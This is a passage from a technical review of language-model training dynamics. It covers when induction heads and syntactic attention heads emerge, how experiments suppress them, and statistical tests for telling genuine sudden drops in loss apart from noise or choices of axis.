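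The case is weaker for bigger and more typical models. Most transformers also contain MLP layers, which process the vector at each position separately. Removing an attention head can disturb an MLP layer that relies on its output, so the measured effect may overstate or understate the head's own role. Olsson and colleagues therefore treat the ablations in small models with MLP layers as only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism. They ran no ablations on the full-scale models, which would have taken too much compute, and they had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each. The evidence for the full-scale models is mainly that several things changed together. The models may, for example, have learned at this point to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads as just one result.

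The agreement among the 34 models is also weaker evidence than it seems. Each model was trained only once, and all except some small models trained only on books were trained on the same text in the same order. An unusual stretch of data could in principle have triggered the transition in many of them at once. In the small models, the learning rate (which controls the size of each update) also stopped rising at 1.5 billion tokens, within the range where the transition occurred. But the smeared-key models went through the transition earlier than controls with the same training setup, so neither the data order nor the learning rate can fully explain the timing.

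### What sets the timing

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the training settings directly. They trained small models on a billion tokens of web text, with between 4 and 512 passages in each batch and between 4 and 2,048 tokens in each passage. They then located the step where the best prefix-matching score began to climb. If *B* is the number of passages per batch and *C* is the length of each passage, heads begin to form after about

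U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

updates. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by about 23%, but each update uses twice as much text, so the model sees about 55% more tokens before the heads form. There is therefore no fixed number of tokens at which induction heads appear. Model size made no significant difference, and the formula also fitted public models with up to 7 billion weights. Repeating six of the configurations with different random seeds gave similar timings.

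For the Pythia batch settings, the formula gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) examined eight checkpoints of each Pythia model and found that induction heads had emerged by around step 1,000, which is roughly consistent with this estimate. The formula is much less accurate for the small models of Olsson and colleagues, which were trained on batches of roughly 120 passages of 8,192 tokens each. It gives about 0.4 billion tokens for those models, but the transition came at 1 to 3 billion. Their passages were four times longer than any in the main experiments behind the formula, and a learning rate that rose slowly over the first 1.5 billion tokens may also have delayed the heads.

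When Aoyama and colleagues changed the share of passages containing a repeated pair of tokens, induction heads began to form at about the same step, but with more repetition their scores climbed faster and ended higher. No induction heads formed when only 30% of passages contained a repeat, or when passages were 16 tokens or shorter.

They then generated artificial text to separate two properties of repetition. Frequency is how often a token A comes up again after an earlier [A][B], and reliability is how often B then follows. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. No induction heads formed when A recurred at 90% of positions but B followed only 10% of the time. They did form when A recurred at 10% of positions and B followed 90% of the time, although 9% of all tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases. Copying is worth learning only if it is usually right, because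 each wrong guess lowers the probability the model gives the true next token, as with "Mrs Potter".

In *Patterning* (2026), giving less weight in training to tokens that fit the induction pattern almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming in a very small model. Giving those tokens more weight made the heads form earlier and become stronger.

A steady supply of similar training examples can produce a sudden drop in loss. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which examples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over the whole run, although the heads formed abruptly. Helpful examples from before or after the transition worked just as well when the researchers moved them into it. The heads still formed when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in that window. An unusual stretch of text therefore probably did not trigger the transition in Olsson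 and colleagues' models.

### How much of in-context learning is copying?

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads might be the main mechanism of in-context learning in large models. Some of their evidence came from heads that did more than literal copying. In their 13-billion-parameter model, one head that met the definition of an induction head also helped translate between English, French and German. Another attended to earlier examples of the same category, such as a month followed by an animal, even when the words differed.

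Later research has weakened the broader claim, partly because "in-context learning" has two meanings. Olsson and colleagues meant that predictions improve as the context gets longer, while many other researchers mean few-shot learning, where the model completes a new example of a task after a few worked examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt compared both kinds of in-context learning in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, looking at induction heads and at function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate.

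Induction heads and function-vector heads overlap somewhat in behaviour, so Yin and Steinhardt removed each kind while keeping the strongest heads of the other. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads did, whereas removing function-vector heads reduced it considerably. The in-context learning score, which is the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, showed a different pattern. In models with over 345 million weights, it depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as models grew. The score is therefore a poor guide to few-shot ability.

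Induction heads remain essential for some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences predictable only from context. Removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing, and severely harmed one with 3 billion. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found a separate set of heads that copy whole words or concepts rather than single tokens. When they removed the ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly.

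Induction heads could still be a necessary step towards few-shot learning. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy began to rise around the time induction heads appeared. Function-vector heads emerged much later, around step 16,000, and many had behaved like induction heads earlier in training.

Şahin and colleagues tested this possibility by training one model with 1 billion weights in the usual way and another with some tokens excluded from the loss. The excluded tokens were the 31.7% that complete a repeated pair, so there was little training pressure to learn copying. After 5,000 steps, the second model completed repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random, scored 93.5%, so the second model's low score was due to which tokens were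 excluded.

The sudden transition disappeared without the incentive to copy. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, most of them abruptly. Only one did so in the altered model, and it took 1,800 steps. Yet few-shot learning developed at about the same time in both. On 34 tasks that called for something other than copying, such as naming a country's capital, the altered model scored 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. When the researchers kept the correct answer out of the prompt's examples, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%.

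When they recalculated the gap between the 50th and 500th tokens for the ordinary model, using only texts where copying could predict neither token, the sudden rise disappeared. The jump in the in-context learning score therefore comes mainly from tokens that the model can copy, while its ability to use context for other tokens develops more gradually. The main comparison used one random seed and stopped at 19,900 steps, though two other seeds and a larger model showed similar trends. Accuracy was low on many of the tasks, so induction heads might still matter for harder kinds of few-shot learning that models of this size can't do.

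## What changes suddenly when a masked model learns syntactic attention?

Early in the training of masked models such as BERT, some attention heads suddenly begin to link grammatically related words, like a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure (SAS). In their BERT models, SAS formed within a short window as the average loss dropped steeply, and the models became better at grammar soon afterwards.

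### Reading grammar from attention

A dependency parse describes a sentence by linking each word to its parent, the word it modifies or depends on. The invented sentence "The small bird builds ugly nests" has five such links:

| Word | Parent | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| The | bird | determiner of a noun |
| small | bird | adjective modifying a noun |
| bird | builds | subject of a verb |
| builds | none | main verb |
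| ugly | nests | adjective modifying a noun |
| nests | builds | direct object of a verb |

These links help a model predict masked words. If "nests" is masked, "builds" limits the answer to things that can be built, and "ugly" makes a noun likely.

Nobody teaches BERT about dependencies, but *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) showed that some of the 144 heads in a trained model follow them. Individual heads found the direct objects of verbs and the determiners of nouns with more than 75% accuracy. Chen and colleagues adapted the method to follow SAS through training:

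1. Convert attention between tokens into attention between words. For a word with several tokens, add up the attention they receive and average the attention they give.
2. For each head and each word, find the other word with the largest attention weight to or from it. This is the head's guess at the parent.
3. For each type of relation, keep the head that guesses best.
4. Count how often these chosen heads are right.

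The result is the unlabeled attachment score (UAS):

UAS = (words whose parent the chosen head finds) / (words that have a parent)

If the chosen heads found four of the five parents in the example, the UAS would be 80%. The score takes its name from research on parsers, programs that work out a sentence's grammar, but this version is easier because it uses the correct relation label to decide which head to use, and a parser isn't given that label. A high UAS therefore means that heads have specialised, not that the model contains a parser. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and Bordia, 2019) found heads that specialised in some relations, but no single head that parsed whole sentences much better than a trivial baseline.

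To measure grammatical ability from the outside, Chen and colleagues used *BLiMP* (2019), a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, which a program generated from linguists' templates. Only one sentence in each pair is acceptable. One pair contrasts "These patients do respect themselves" with the same sentence ending in "himself". The model scores each sentence by predicting every token in turn with only that token masked:

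PLL(x) = Σ ln p(xᵢ | all the other tokens)

A sentence's pseudo-log-likelihood is the sum of its per-token losses with the sign reversed. The model gets a pair of sentences right if the acceptable one has the higher score, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

### Two transitions in one drop

Chen and colleagues trained BERT-Base, the smaller of the two original BERT sizes, on books and Wikipedia with three random seeds. In all three runs, the average loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps.

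UAS jumped at the start of this drop and then levelled off, while the loss kept falling fast. BLiMP accuracy began rising sharply during the second part of the drop. Chen and colleagues call these two moments the structure onset and the capabilities onset, and place each where its measure accelerates most. Both transitions also appeared with continuous measures and other time axes.

Accuracy jumped at the structure onset on most tasks in GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that the model briefly trains on beforehand. Most categories of BLiMP improved at the capabilities onset, but accuracy in some fell at the structure onset, so the new attention pattern may at first have disrupted predictions that had been working.

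This drop is easy to see in the training curve, probably because nearly every word has a grammatical parent, so heads that find parents can help at most masked positions. The average loss doesn't show that the drop has two stages, or that either stage is related to grammar.

### Suppressing and promoting the structure

The order of events suggests that SAS makes the later grammatical ability possible, but both could have another cause. To test this, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalises or rewards attention between grammatically related words:

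L(x) = L_MLM(x) + λ Σᵢ Σ_{j∈D(i)} γ(i, j)

γ(i, j) = max_h α_ij^h + max_h α_ji^h

L_MLM is the ordinary masked-prediction loss, D(i) is the set of words whose parent is word *i*, and α_ij^h is the attention that head *h* gives from word *i* to word *j*. The maximum runs over every head in every layer, so the penalty applies even if only one head attends to these links. A positive λ suppresses SAS and a negative λ promotes it. An automatic parser supplied the dependency links for the training text.

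After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Training | Average loss (nats) | BLiMP accuracy | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 |
| SAS promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 |
| SAS suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 |
| SAS suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 |

(The caption of the original table puts 100,000 steps at about 13 million tokens. With 256 passages of 512 tokens in each batch, the correct figure is about 13 billion.)

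Suppressing syntactic attention structure (SAS) throughout training raised the average loss by 0.25 nats, so the correct token was typically about 22% less probable. It also prevented the sharp rise in BLiMP accuracy. Promoting SAS helped early in training, but by 100,000 steps it had raised the loss by 0.62 nats without improving accuracy on BLiMP's grammar tests.

The later results show more clearly that models with similar average loss can differ in grammatical ability. By 300,000 steps, the suppressed models had reached a loss of 1.76, almost the same as the ordinary models at 100,000 steps. But their BLiMP accuracy was 62%, compared with 74% for the ordinary models at that point. The size of the gap is uncertain, since there were only three seeds and the standard error on the 62% was 5 points. The suppressed models' GLUE score, however, had nearly caught up, at 0.73.

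Briefly suppressing SAS had a small benefit, so Chen and colleagues argue that SAS competes with another useful way to predict masked words. When they suppressed SAS, the average loss began to fall quickly at around 6,000 steps, well before the usual drop. They call this the alternative strategy onset.

The effect of removing the penalty depended on the timing. After brief suppression, SAS formed sooner and more strongly than usual, but after long suppression UAS never jumped. Removing the penalty during the alternative transition, at around 6,000 steps, produced the worst models. Models whose suppression stopped at 3,000 steps had an advantage at first, but by 300,000 steps they and the ordinary models both had a loss of 1.55.

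### What the smooth part of the curve concealed

After the early break at around 6,000 steps, the suppressed models' average loss fell gradually. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues looked for changes hidden in this stretch by testing how well the models used contexts of different lengths. For each length *n*, they took a random segment of *n* + 1 tokens from each of 1,000 documents, masked one token in each segment, and averaged the probabilities the model gave to the masked tokens.

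In the suppressed models, this average rose sharply for the longest segments first and then for each shorter length in turn, while the ordinary loss curve stayed smooth. In the ordinary models, all lengths seemed to improve together at the structure onset, but they may have jumped in quick succession between checkpoints, which were further apart by then.

This is the paper's best evidence for changes that the average loss hides, but each curve is a mean over about 1,000 different masked tokens. Chen and colleagues did not plot the loss on any single token over training. A jump in this mean, like a bump in the average loss, shows that many tokens improved together, but not whether each improved in a single step, or how many improved gradually or got worse.

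The curves also average probability rather than loss, so they mostly reflect tokens to which the model gives a substantial probability and could miss large drops in loss on the rest. For example, if one token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, its loss drops by a large amount, but the mean probability over 1,000 tokens rises by only 0.000009.

The short segments also differ from the text used to compute the loss curve. Those models trained on passages of 512 tokens, so an isolated fragment of four or five tokens is an unusual input. A model could suddenly get better at fragments while improving gradually on full passages. If so, the jumps didn't appear in the average loss because it didn't include the fragments, not because other tokens diluted or cancelled them. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude only that a smooth loss on ordinary text can hide transitions on other kinds of text.

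They think the alternative strategy relies more on the meaning of distant words than on nearby grammar. The breakthrough on long segments fits this idea, as does the suppressed models' attention, which was less concentrated on the nearest words. The attention evidence is weak, though, because the paper's text and figure captions contradict each other about whether each head's attention became more or less spread out, and because attention weights are an unreliable guide to which words influence a prediction.

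### Does grammar depend on the attention structure?

Chen and colleagues found no relationship between UAS and either BLiMP accuracy or average loss in MultiBERTs, a public set of 25 BERT models that differ only in their random seeds. If SAS produces grammatical ability, models with more of it might be expected to have better grammar. They report R² values of −317 and −2,821, but a fitted straight line can't give a negative R² on its own data, so the scatter plots are better evidence. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared 32 models of various designs and likewise found that the amount of syntax a probe could extract from a model's internal vectors did not explain its BLiMP performance.

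The lack of correlation is compatible with the suppression experiment if a model needs only a certain amount of SAS. Finished BERT models would normally have enough, so the remaining differences between them wouldn't matter. When Chen and colleagues promoted SAS, BLiMP accuracy began its sharp rise before UAS had levelled off, which also points to a threshold.

A harder problem is that the penalty discourages every head from attending between related words for any purpose, as well as stopping heads from specialising. To choose between "builds" and "build", a model has to know whether the subject is "bird" or "birds", and the penalty weakens attention between subject and verb. The suppressed models may do badly on BLiMP because they have poorer access to the relevant words, whether or not specialised heads are the best way to use them. Penalising attention between unrelated words that are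 equally close together would help to separate these explanations. Chen and colleagues accept that the true cause could be a pattern closely associated with SAS rather than SAS itself.

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, applied nearly the same penalty to small two-layer next-token models. With λ = 0.001, UAS rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, and with λ = 0.01 it hardly rose. After the point where SAS would normally have formed, BLiMP accuracy was highest without the penalty and lowest with the stronger one. This makes it less likely that the effect is an accident of one training setup, although the stronger penalty also restricts access to related words more severely.

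The unpenalised model shows that some grammatical ability can develop before SAS. Its BLiMP accuracy was already rising at around 4 million tokens, before UAS jumped between 16 million and 64 million. Accuracy paused during the later part of that jump and then rose again. SAS could therefore be needed for only part of what BLiMP measures.

Evidence from finished models is even weaker. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads in GPT-2 small, a next-token model. These heads usually attend from a verb to its subject. Timkey and Linzen forced them to attend to the wrong noun, such as "bed" instead of "flower" in "The flower by the bed is…", and measured which noun the model's next-word predictions suited. A score of 1 means the predictions match those for a sentence with only the true subject, and 0 means they match those for a sentence with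 only the other noun. The average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the predictions still mostly suited the true subject.

In 12% of simulations, redirecting four random heads had a larger effect than redirecting the subject heads, which is too often to show that the subject heads are special on this measure. On a broader measure that compared the probabilities of all possible next words, the figure was 3.5%, just under Timkey and Linzen's 5% threshold. They suggest that the model may have other sources of the same information, or that the heads mattered more earlier in training and are now left over. GPT-2 has no public checkpoints for testing the second idea.

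*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) found that the parts of the Pythia models responsible for subject–verb agreement changed after the behaviour had stabilised. In the version with 1 billion weights, two attention heads controlled agreement early in training and a different head controlled it later. An experiment on a finished model can therefore miss the heads that mattered when the ability appeared.

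The suppression experiments, which intervene during training, give good evidence that attention between related words helps a model acquire grammar. They give weaker evidence that the specialised heads are necessary, and they don't show that a finished model still relies on the heads that formed first.

### Other masked models

The MultiBERTs runs only partly replicate this result. In the five runs with intermediate checkpoints, Chen and colleagues found that UAS rose sharply and levelled off within the first 20,000 steps. BLiMP accuracy apparently rose in the same period. The checkpoints are too far apart to show when either rise began or which came first.

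Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, trained BERT-Small, which has four layers of eight heads, from five random seeds. Each run reused a fixed collection of 1,000 to 60,000 passages, each 128 tokens long. When the collection was large enough, UAS rose abruptly during training and the loss dropped with it. With small collections, the model began to overfit early and the abrupt rise didn't occur.

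UAS at the best checkpoint of each run also rose sharply as the size of the collection increased. The four most common grammatical relations appeared at about the same size, which suggests that the model acquires them together. That would help explain why the drop is large enough to see in the average. The replication isn't fully independent, since Catteau and colleagues adapted the original code. They also calculated overall UAS from one best head for all relations, so their scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

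In ordinary training, a model at a later step has both made more updates and seen more text, and either could trigger the change. Catteau and colleagues studied the connection in a simplified attention model that they could solve mathematically. Near the start of training, a head's alignment *m* with a useful feature of the data grows as

m(t) = m(0) × e^(Ct)

where *C* measures how sharply the loss curves downwards in the direction of that feature. As in Saxe and colleagues' two-layer networks, a tiny starting value produces a long plateau before the rise. When a strong penalty keeps the weights small, the same *C* also sets how much data the model needs before a specialised head lowers the training objective. A sudden change during training can therefore reflect a threshold in the amount of data. The BERT-Small results are consistent with this explanation, though experiments on models of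 one size can't establish a mathematically sharp threshold.

Masked models also learn things other than grammar suddenly. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024), a BERT model learned to fill in the missing entries of numerical matrices, and its training loss dropped abruptly at around step 15,000. Before the drop, the model copied the entries it could see and put zero in the gaps.

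## How is a sudden drop told apart from noise or a choice of axis?

A loss curve can appear to drop suddenly for reasons that have little to do with what the model learned. The drop may be random variation or an effect of the choice of axes, or the curve may be one striking example out of millions. Chen and colleagues dated the transitions in their BERT models with a formula for the sharpest bend in a curve. The formula lets different researchers date a transition consistently, but it doesn't show whether a transition happened.

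### Finding the sharpest bend

For any measure *f*, such as a loss or an accuracy, Chen and colleagues compare the change over the next Δ steps with the change over the previous Δ steps:

break(*f*, Δ) = the time *t* that maximises [*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

The quantity to maximise is a second difference. It is zero on a straight line, positive where the curve bends upwards and negative where it bends downwards. Here it is for three invented loss curves, with Δ = 1,000 steps:

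| Step | Sudden drop | Second difference | Smooth decline | Second difference | Flat with noise | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.0 | | 5.0 | | 3.0 | |
| 2,000 | 5.0 | −0.1 | 4.0 | +0.3 | 3.1 | −0.3 |
| 3,000 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 | +0.2 | 2.9 | +0.5 |
| 4,000 | 4.8 | −2.7 | 2.8 | +0.1 | 3.2 | −0.5 |
| 5,000 | 2.0 | +2.6 | 2.4 | +0.1 | 3.0 | +0.3 |
| 6,000 | 1.8 | +0.2 | 2.1 | +0.1 | 3.1 | −0.4 |
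| 7,000 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 1.9 | +0.1 | 2.8 | +0.4 |
| 8,000 | 1.7 | | 1.8 | | 2.9 | |

The formula returns step 5,000 for the first curve, 2,000 for the second and 3,000 for the third, although only the first has a sudden drop. On the smooth decline it returns the earliest step it can, and on the flat curve it returns a step determined by noise.

Even on the first curve, step 5,000 is where the drop levels off. It begins at step 4,000, where the second difference is most negative. The formula needs the opposite sign to find the start of a drop in loss. The structure and capabilities onsets don't have this problem because Chen and colleagues calculated them from UAS and BLiMP accuracy, which rise.

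The size of the second difference is more informative than its position, but noise inflates it. If each measurement has an independent error with standard deviation *s*, the second difference has a standard deviation of √6 × *s*, or about 2.4*s*. On a flat curve with 150 checkpoints and noise of 0.2 nats, the largest second difference would typically exceed 1 nat. The formula is therefore more reliable for an average over thousands of test sentences than for the loss of one token.

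Schaeffer and colleagues use a different statistic, the emergence score from the BIG-Bench project. Its magnitude is the curve's total range divided by the size of a typical step (the square root of the median squared step). The three curves in the table score 33, 8 and 2, so this statistic does single out the sudden drop.

The emergence score can miss a large jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Their emergence score is only 8.5, below the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues used, despite the final jump of 70 points. The emergence score also grows with the number of measurements, so a straight line with 150 intervals scores 150. It is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a smooth curve would score at the same checkpoints.

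### The time axis

The transition that Olsson and colleagues found, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, looks almost instant on a linear axis because it takes up only 1.25% of the plot in a run of 200 billion tokens. But the total number of tokens seen doubles during that window, and on a logarithmic axis every doubling has the same width. If the first batch contains a million tokens and the axis starts there, the run spans nearly 18 doublings, so the window takes up about 6% of the plot.

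A smooth curve can change its appearance even more. Suppose the excess loss is 4 × *t*^−0.5 nats, where *t* is in thousands of steps:

| Step | Excess loss (nats) | Position on a linear axis | Position on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 4,000 | 2.0 | 5% | 33% |
| 16,000 | 1.0 | 24% | 67% |
| 64,000 | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

On a linear time axis, more than half of the fall happens in the first 5% of the plot, so the loss seems to drop suddenly and then level off. On a logarithmic time axis, the same part of the fall takes up a third of the plot. If the loss axis is also logarithmic, the curve becomes a straight line and the formula detects no bend.

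A logarithmic time axis can also make a steady decline look like a sudden drop. If a loss falls by the same amount at every training step, half of the total fall comes in the last doubling of the step count. The curve therefore looks nearly flat across most of the plot and then plunges.

A linear axis shows how many updates a change took, while a logarithmic axis shows how long it took relative to the training before it. A drop that is short on both is harder to dismiss as an effect of the axis. Total training grows by 2% between the Pythia checkpoints at steps 50,000 and 51,000 but doubles between those at steps 1,000 and 2,000, so a jump between neighbouring checkpoints is much better evidence of suddenness late in a run than early. The steep drop in the BERT models, from about 20,000 to 30,000 steps, is an intermediate case because total training grew by half over that period.

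Larger weight updates could also make ordinary progress look sudden by packing it into a few steps. To check for this, Chen and colleagues replaced the step count with three measures of the weights: their overall size, their distance from their starting values, and the length of the path they had travelled. The transitions remained visible on all three axes. The path length is approximate because they had to add up straight-line distances between saved checkpoints. Still, the results make it unlikely that the transitions were just a period of larger updates.

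### The vertical axis

Schaeffer and colleagues object that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look like a jump. They tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, the ability seemed to appear suddenly on longer answers. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong digits, performance improved steadily with size.

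Small test sets made the jump look sharper. A model that is right 0.1% of the time will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues used more questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

A per-token loss has no threshold, so this objection doesn't apply to it directly. But researchers often plot the probability instead, which can exaggerate a jump. Suppose a token's loss falls from 7 nats to 0, by 1 nat every 1,000 steps. Its probability is 0.001 at the start, 0.05 after 4,000 steps, 0.14 after 5,000 and 1 after 7,000. Most of the rise comes in the last 2,000 steps, although the loss fell at a constant rate.

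Baherwani and colleagues plot probabilities, so the long plateaus in their curves could hide gradual progress. The jumps are harder to attribute to the choice of axis. For example, a rise in probability from 0.02 to 0.8 between neighbouring checkpoints would be a 3.7-nat drop in loss.

Chen and colleagues answered the objection by replacing both of their all-or-nothing scores. For syntactic attention, they measured the average attention weight on the correct word instead of how often that word received the largest weight. For BLiMP, they used the acceptable sentence's share of the two sentences' combined probability, *p*/(*p* + *p̄*), where *p* is the probability of the acceptable sentence and *p̄* that of the unacceptable one. Both transitions remained clear.

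The attention result is the stronger of the two. The BLiMP measure is continuous, but it is an S-shaped function of the log-ratio ln(*p*/*p̄*). If the log-ratio rises steadily from −4 to 4, nearly half of the measure's rise happens in the middle quarter of that time. Plotting the log-ratio itself would be a stricter test of whether the change is sudden.

It also helps if several measures change at the same time. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. One badly chosen scoring rule is unlikely to cause them all, though a change in the training settings might.

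### Striking examples and single runs

Anyone who searches enough tokens will find some sharp curves. Michaud and colleagues recorded the losses of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. They call the sharpest and smoothest curves they show extreme examples, and acknowledge that noise could explain the sharp ones.

Suppose someone tracked the loss on 10 million tokens across 150 checkpoints, and every curve was flat apart from independent noise of 0.2 nats. Chance alone would produce about 300,000 drops of at least 1 nat between neighbouring checkpoints. Most would reverse at the next checkpoint, so requiring the loss to stay low would remove nearly all of them. Real fluctuations can last longer, so some false drops would probably remain.

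Fitting a curve to each token's loss isn't enough to identify a sudden drop. Wang and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve, which gives a learning time even if the token improved gradually. It is safer to define a drop using one set of tokens and then count how many tokens in another set meet that definition.

Repeating the run with a new random seed is a more direct check. Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model three times and found tokens whose losses dropped at similar times in all three runs. Independent noise would not produce that agreement, although they again selected which tokens to show.

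A real drop may also come at a different time in each run. Baherwani and colleagues used ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Their repetition task was to predict the last digit of a repeated sequence, and the step at which the correct answer became the model's top prediction varied widely. This never happened in some of the smaller models, but it happened in all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes.

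Averaging runs like these would blend several sudden drops into one gradual decline. Michaud and colleagues suggest checking whether the mean loss across seeds falls smoothly as models grow. But a smooth mean wouldn't rule out sudden changes in individual runs, so researchers need to look at each run separately.

A researcher who uses only one seed may see a sudden jump where other seeds would show smooth improvement, or the reverse. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than those in the training data. As the models grew, performance improved smoothly with some seeds and jumped suddenly with others.

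At many sizes, the runs formed a cluster of failures and a cluster of successes. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest per-token loss in each answer. This is good evidence that the scoring didn't create the difference between runs. But it comes from finished models, so it doesn't show how quickly the successful ones improved.

### Checkpoints and training settings

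Sparse checkpoints make it hard to tell how fast the loss dropped. Olsson and colleagues saved their full-scale models each time the number of steps doubled. For most of these models, the checkpoints fell at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one is inside the window from 2.5 to 5 billion. They saved the small models every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens, giving about 40 checkpoints between 1 and 3 billion tokens, where the transition occurred. The evidence that the transition was abrupt, and not spread evenly over a doubling or more, therefore comes mainly from the small models.

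Changes in the training settings can also bend a loss curve. In Olsson and colleagues' small models, a scheduled reduction in weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero, slightly bent every loss curve at step 4,750. The bump from induction heads came earlier and was absent from the ordinary one-layer models. A bend that appears at the same step in every model probably comes from the schedule, while one that depends on the architecture is more likely to reflect something the model learned.

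The evidence from the two largest models is less clear because their batches began to grow at some point after 2.1 billion tokens, possibly within the transition window. The smaller full-scale models went through the same transition without that change, so batch growth is unlikely to be the main cause.

In the BERT runs, the learning rate stopped rising at step 10,000 and then decreased steadily, so the drop at 20,000 to 30,000 steps did not coincide with a change in the schedule. Chen and colleagues accept that the transitions might disappear with a different architecture or optimizer settings. Even so, they would still be real changes in the models where they occurred.

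Evidence from inside the model can help rule out noise. Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from the checkpoint just after a jump into the checkpoint just before it, and recovered most of the rise in the correct token's probability. However, they chose the 16 heads that helped most on the same prompt they used for the test, so testing those heads on new prompts would be more convincing.

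### Tests for a claimed drop

A claimed drop in a token's loss is much more credible if it passes four tests:

1. Repeated seeds: the drop appears in the separate curves of several runs, even if its timing varies.
2. Dense checkpoints: several checkpoints fall within the drop, and the loss stays low afterwards. No change in the training settings coincides with it.
3. A smooth rival: a gradual curve with realistic noise rarely produces a drop as large when researchers sample it at the same checkpoints and search it in the same way.
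4. A prediction on held-out tokens: the proposed explanation says which other tokens should change at the same time, and researchers check it on tokens they did not use to find the drop. If induction heads are the explanation, tokens that complete a repeated pair should improve, and tokens that break one should get worse.

A curve that fails these tests can still contain a sudden change hidden by other changes on the same token. Kangaslahti and colleagues call this a hidden breakthrough.

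## How common are sudden drops among the tokens of natural text?

In 2022, Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum conjectured that large language models change suddenly throughout training, and that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small sudden changes. This idea strongly influenced Michaud and colleagues' quantization model. Several groups have since tracked the loss on hundreds of thousands or millions of tokens from ordinary text. They found clear examples of sudden drops, but have not established what share of tokens improve this way.

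### What would count as evidence

Nanda and Lieberum argued that if most of a model's abilities depend on circuits with several parts, most of those abilities should arrive abruptly. Like the two heads behind induction, the parts of a circuit may be useful only together, so once they partly work, each improvement to one makes the others improve faster. In one toy test, a small transformer learned to add five-digit numbers, and the loss on each of the six digits of the answer had its own sudden drop. Nanda and Lieberum presented the extension to large models as speculation.

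The conjecture is about circuits, but a per-token loss measures the combined effect of every circuit that helps predict the token. The loss should fall in one drop if the token depends on one circuit, but if the token depends on 20 circuits that form at different times, the loss falls in 20 small steps and the curve looks gradual. Finding that most tokens drop suddenly would therefore strongly support the conjecture, but it could still be true if few do.

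A useful count would apply one fixed definition of "sudden" to randomly chosen tokens.

### Tokens across model sizes

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on 10 million tokens from a held-out part of the Pile, the public text collection used to train them. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion weights, not counting the embedding weights that convert tokens to vectors and back. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size, but more typically it improved at several sizes.

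"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" borrows two terms from genetics, where a monogenic trait depends on a single gene and a polygenic trait on many. The paper calls an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill a quantum. Predicting a monogenic token depends on a single quantum, while predicting a polygenic token depends on several, each of which lowers the loss a little. On this account, most tokens in natural text are polygenic to some extent.

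"Most" is an impression from inspecting many curves. Michaud and colleagues give no rule for sorting them and no percentages. The two labels also assume the theory is correct. A gradual curve shows that the loss fell gradually, and calling the token polygenic adds the claim that it fell in discrete steps too small to see.

The distribution of losses is also evidence against the simplest version of the theory. In the artificial parity task, a network has either learned a subtask or can only guess, so losses cluster around two values. Losses on real text don't form two clusters. Values near zero are by far the most common, but most of the average comes from tokens with losses of roughly 3.5 to 7 nats. Sudden drops could still be common if the losses of different tokens started and finished at different levels.

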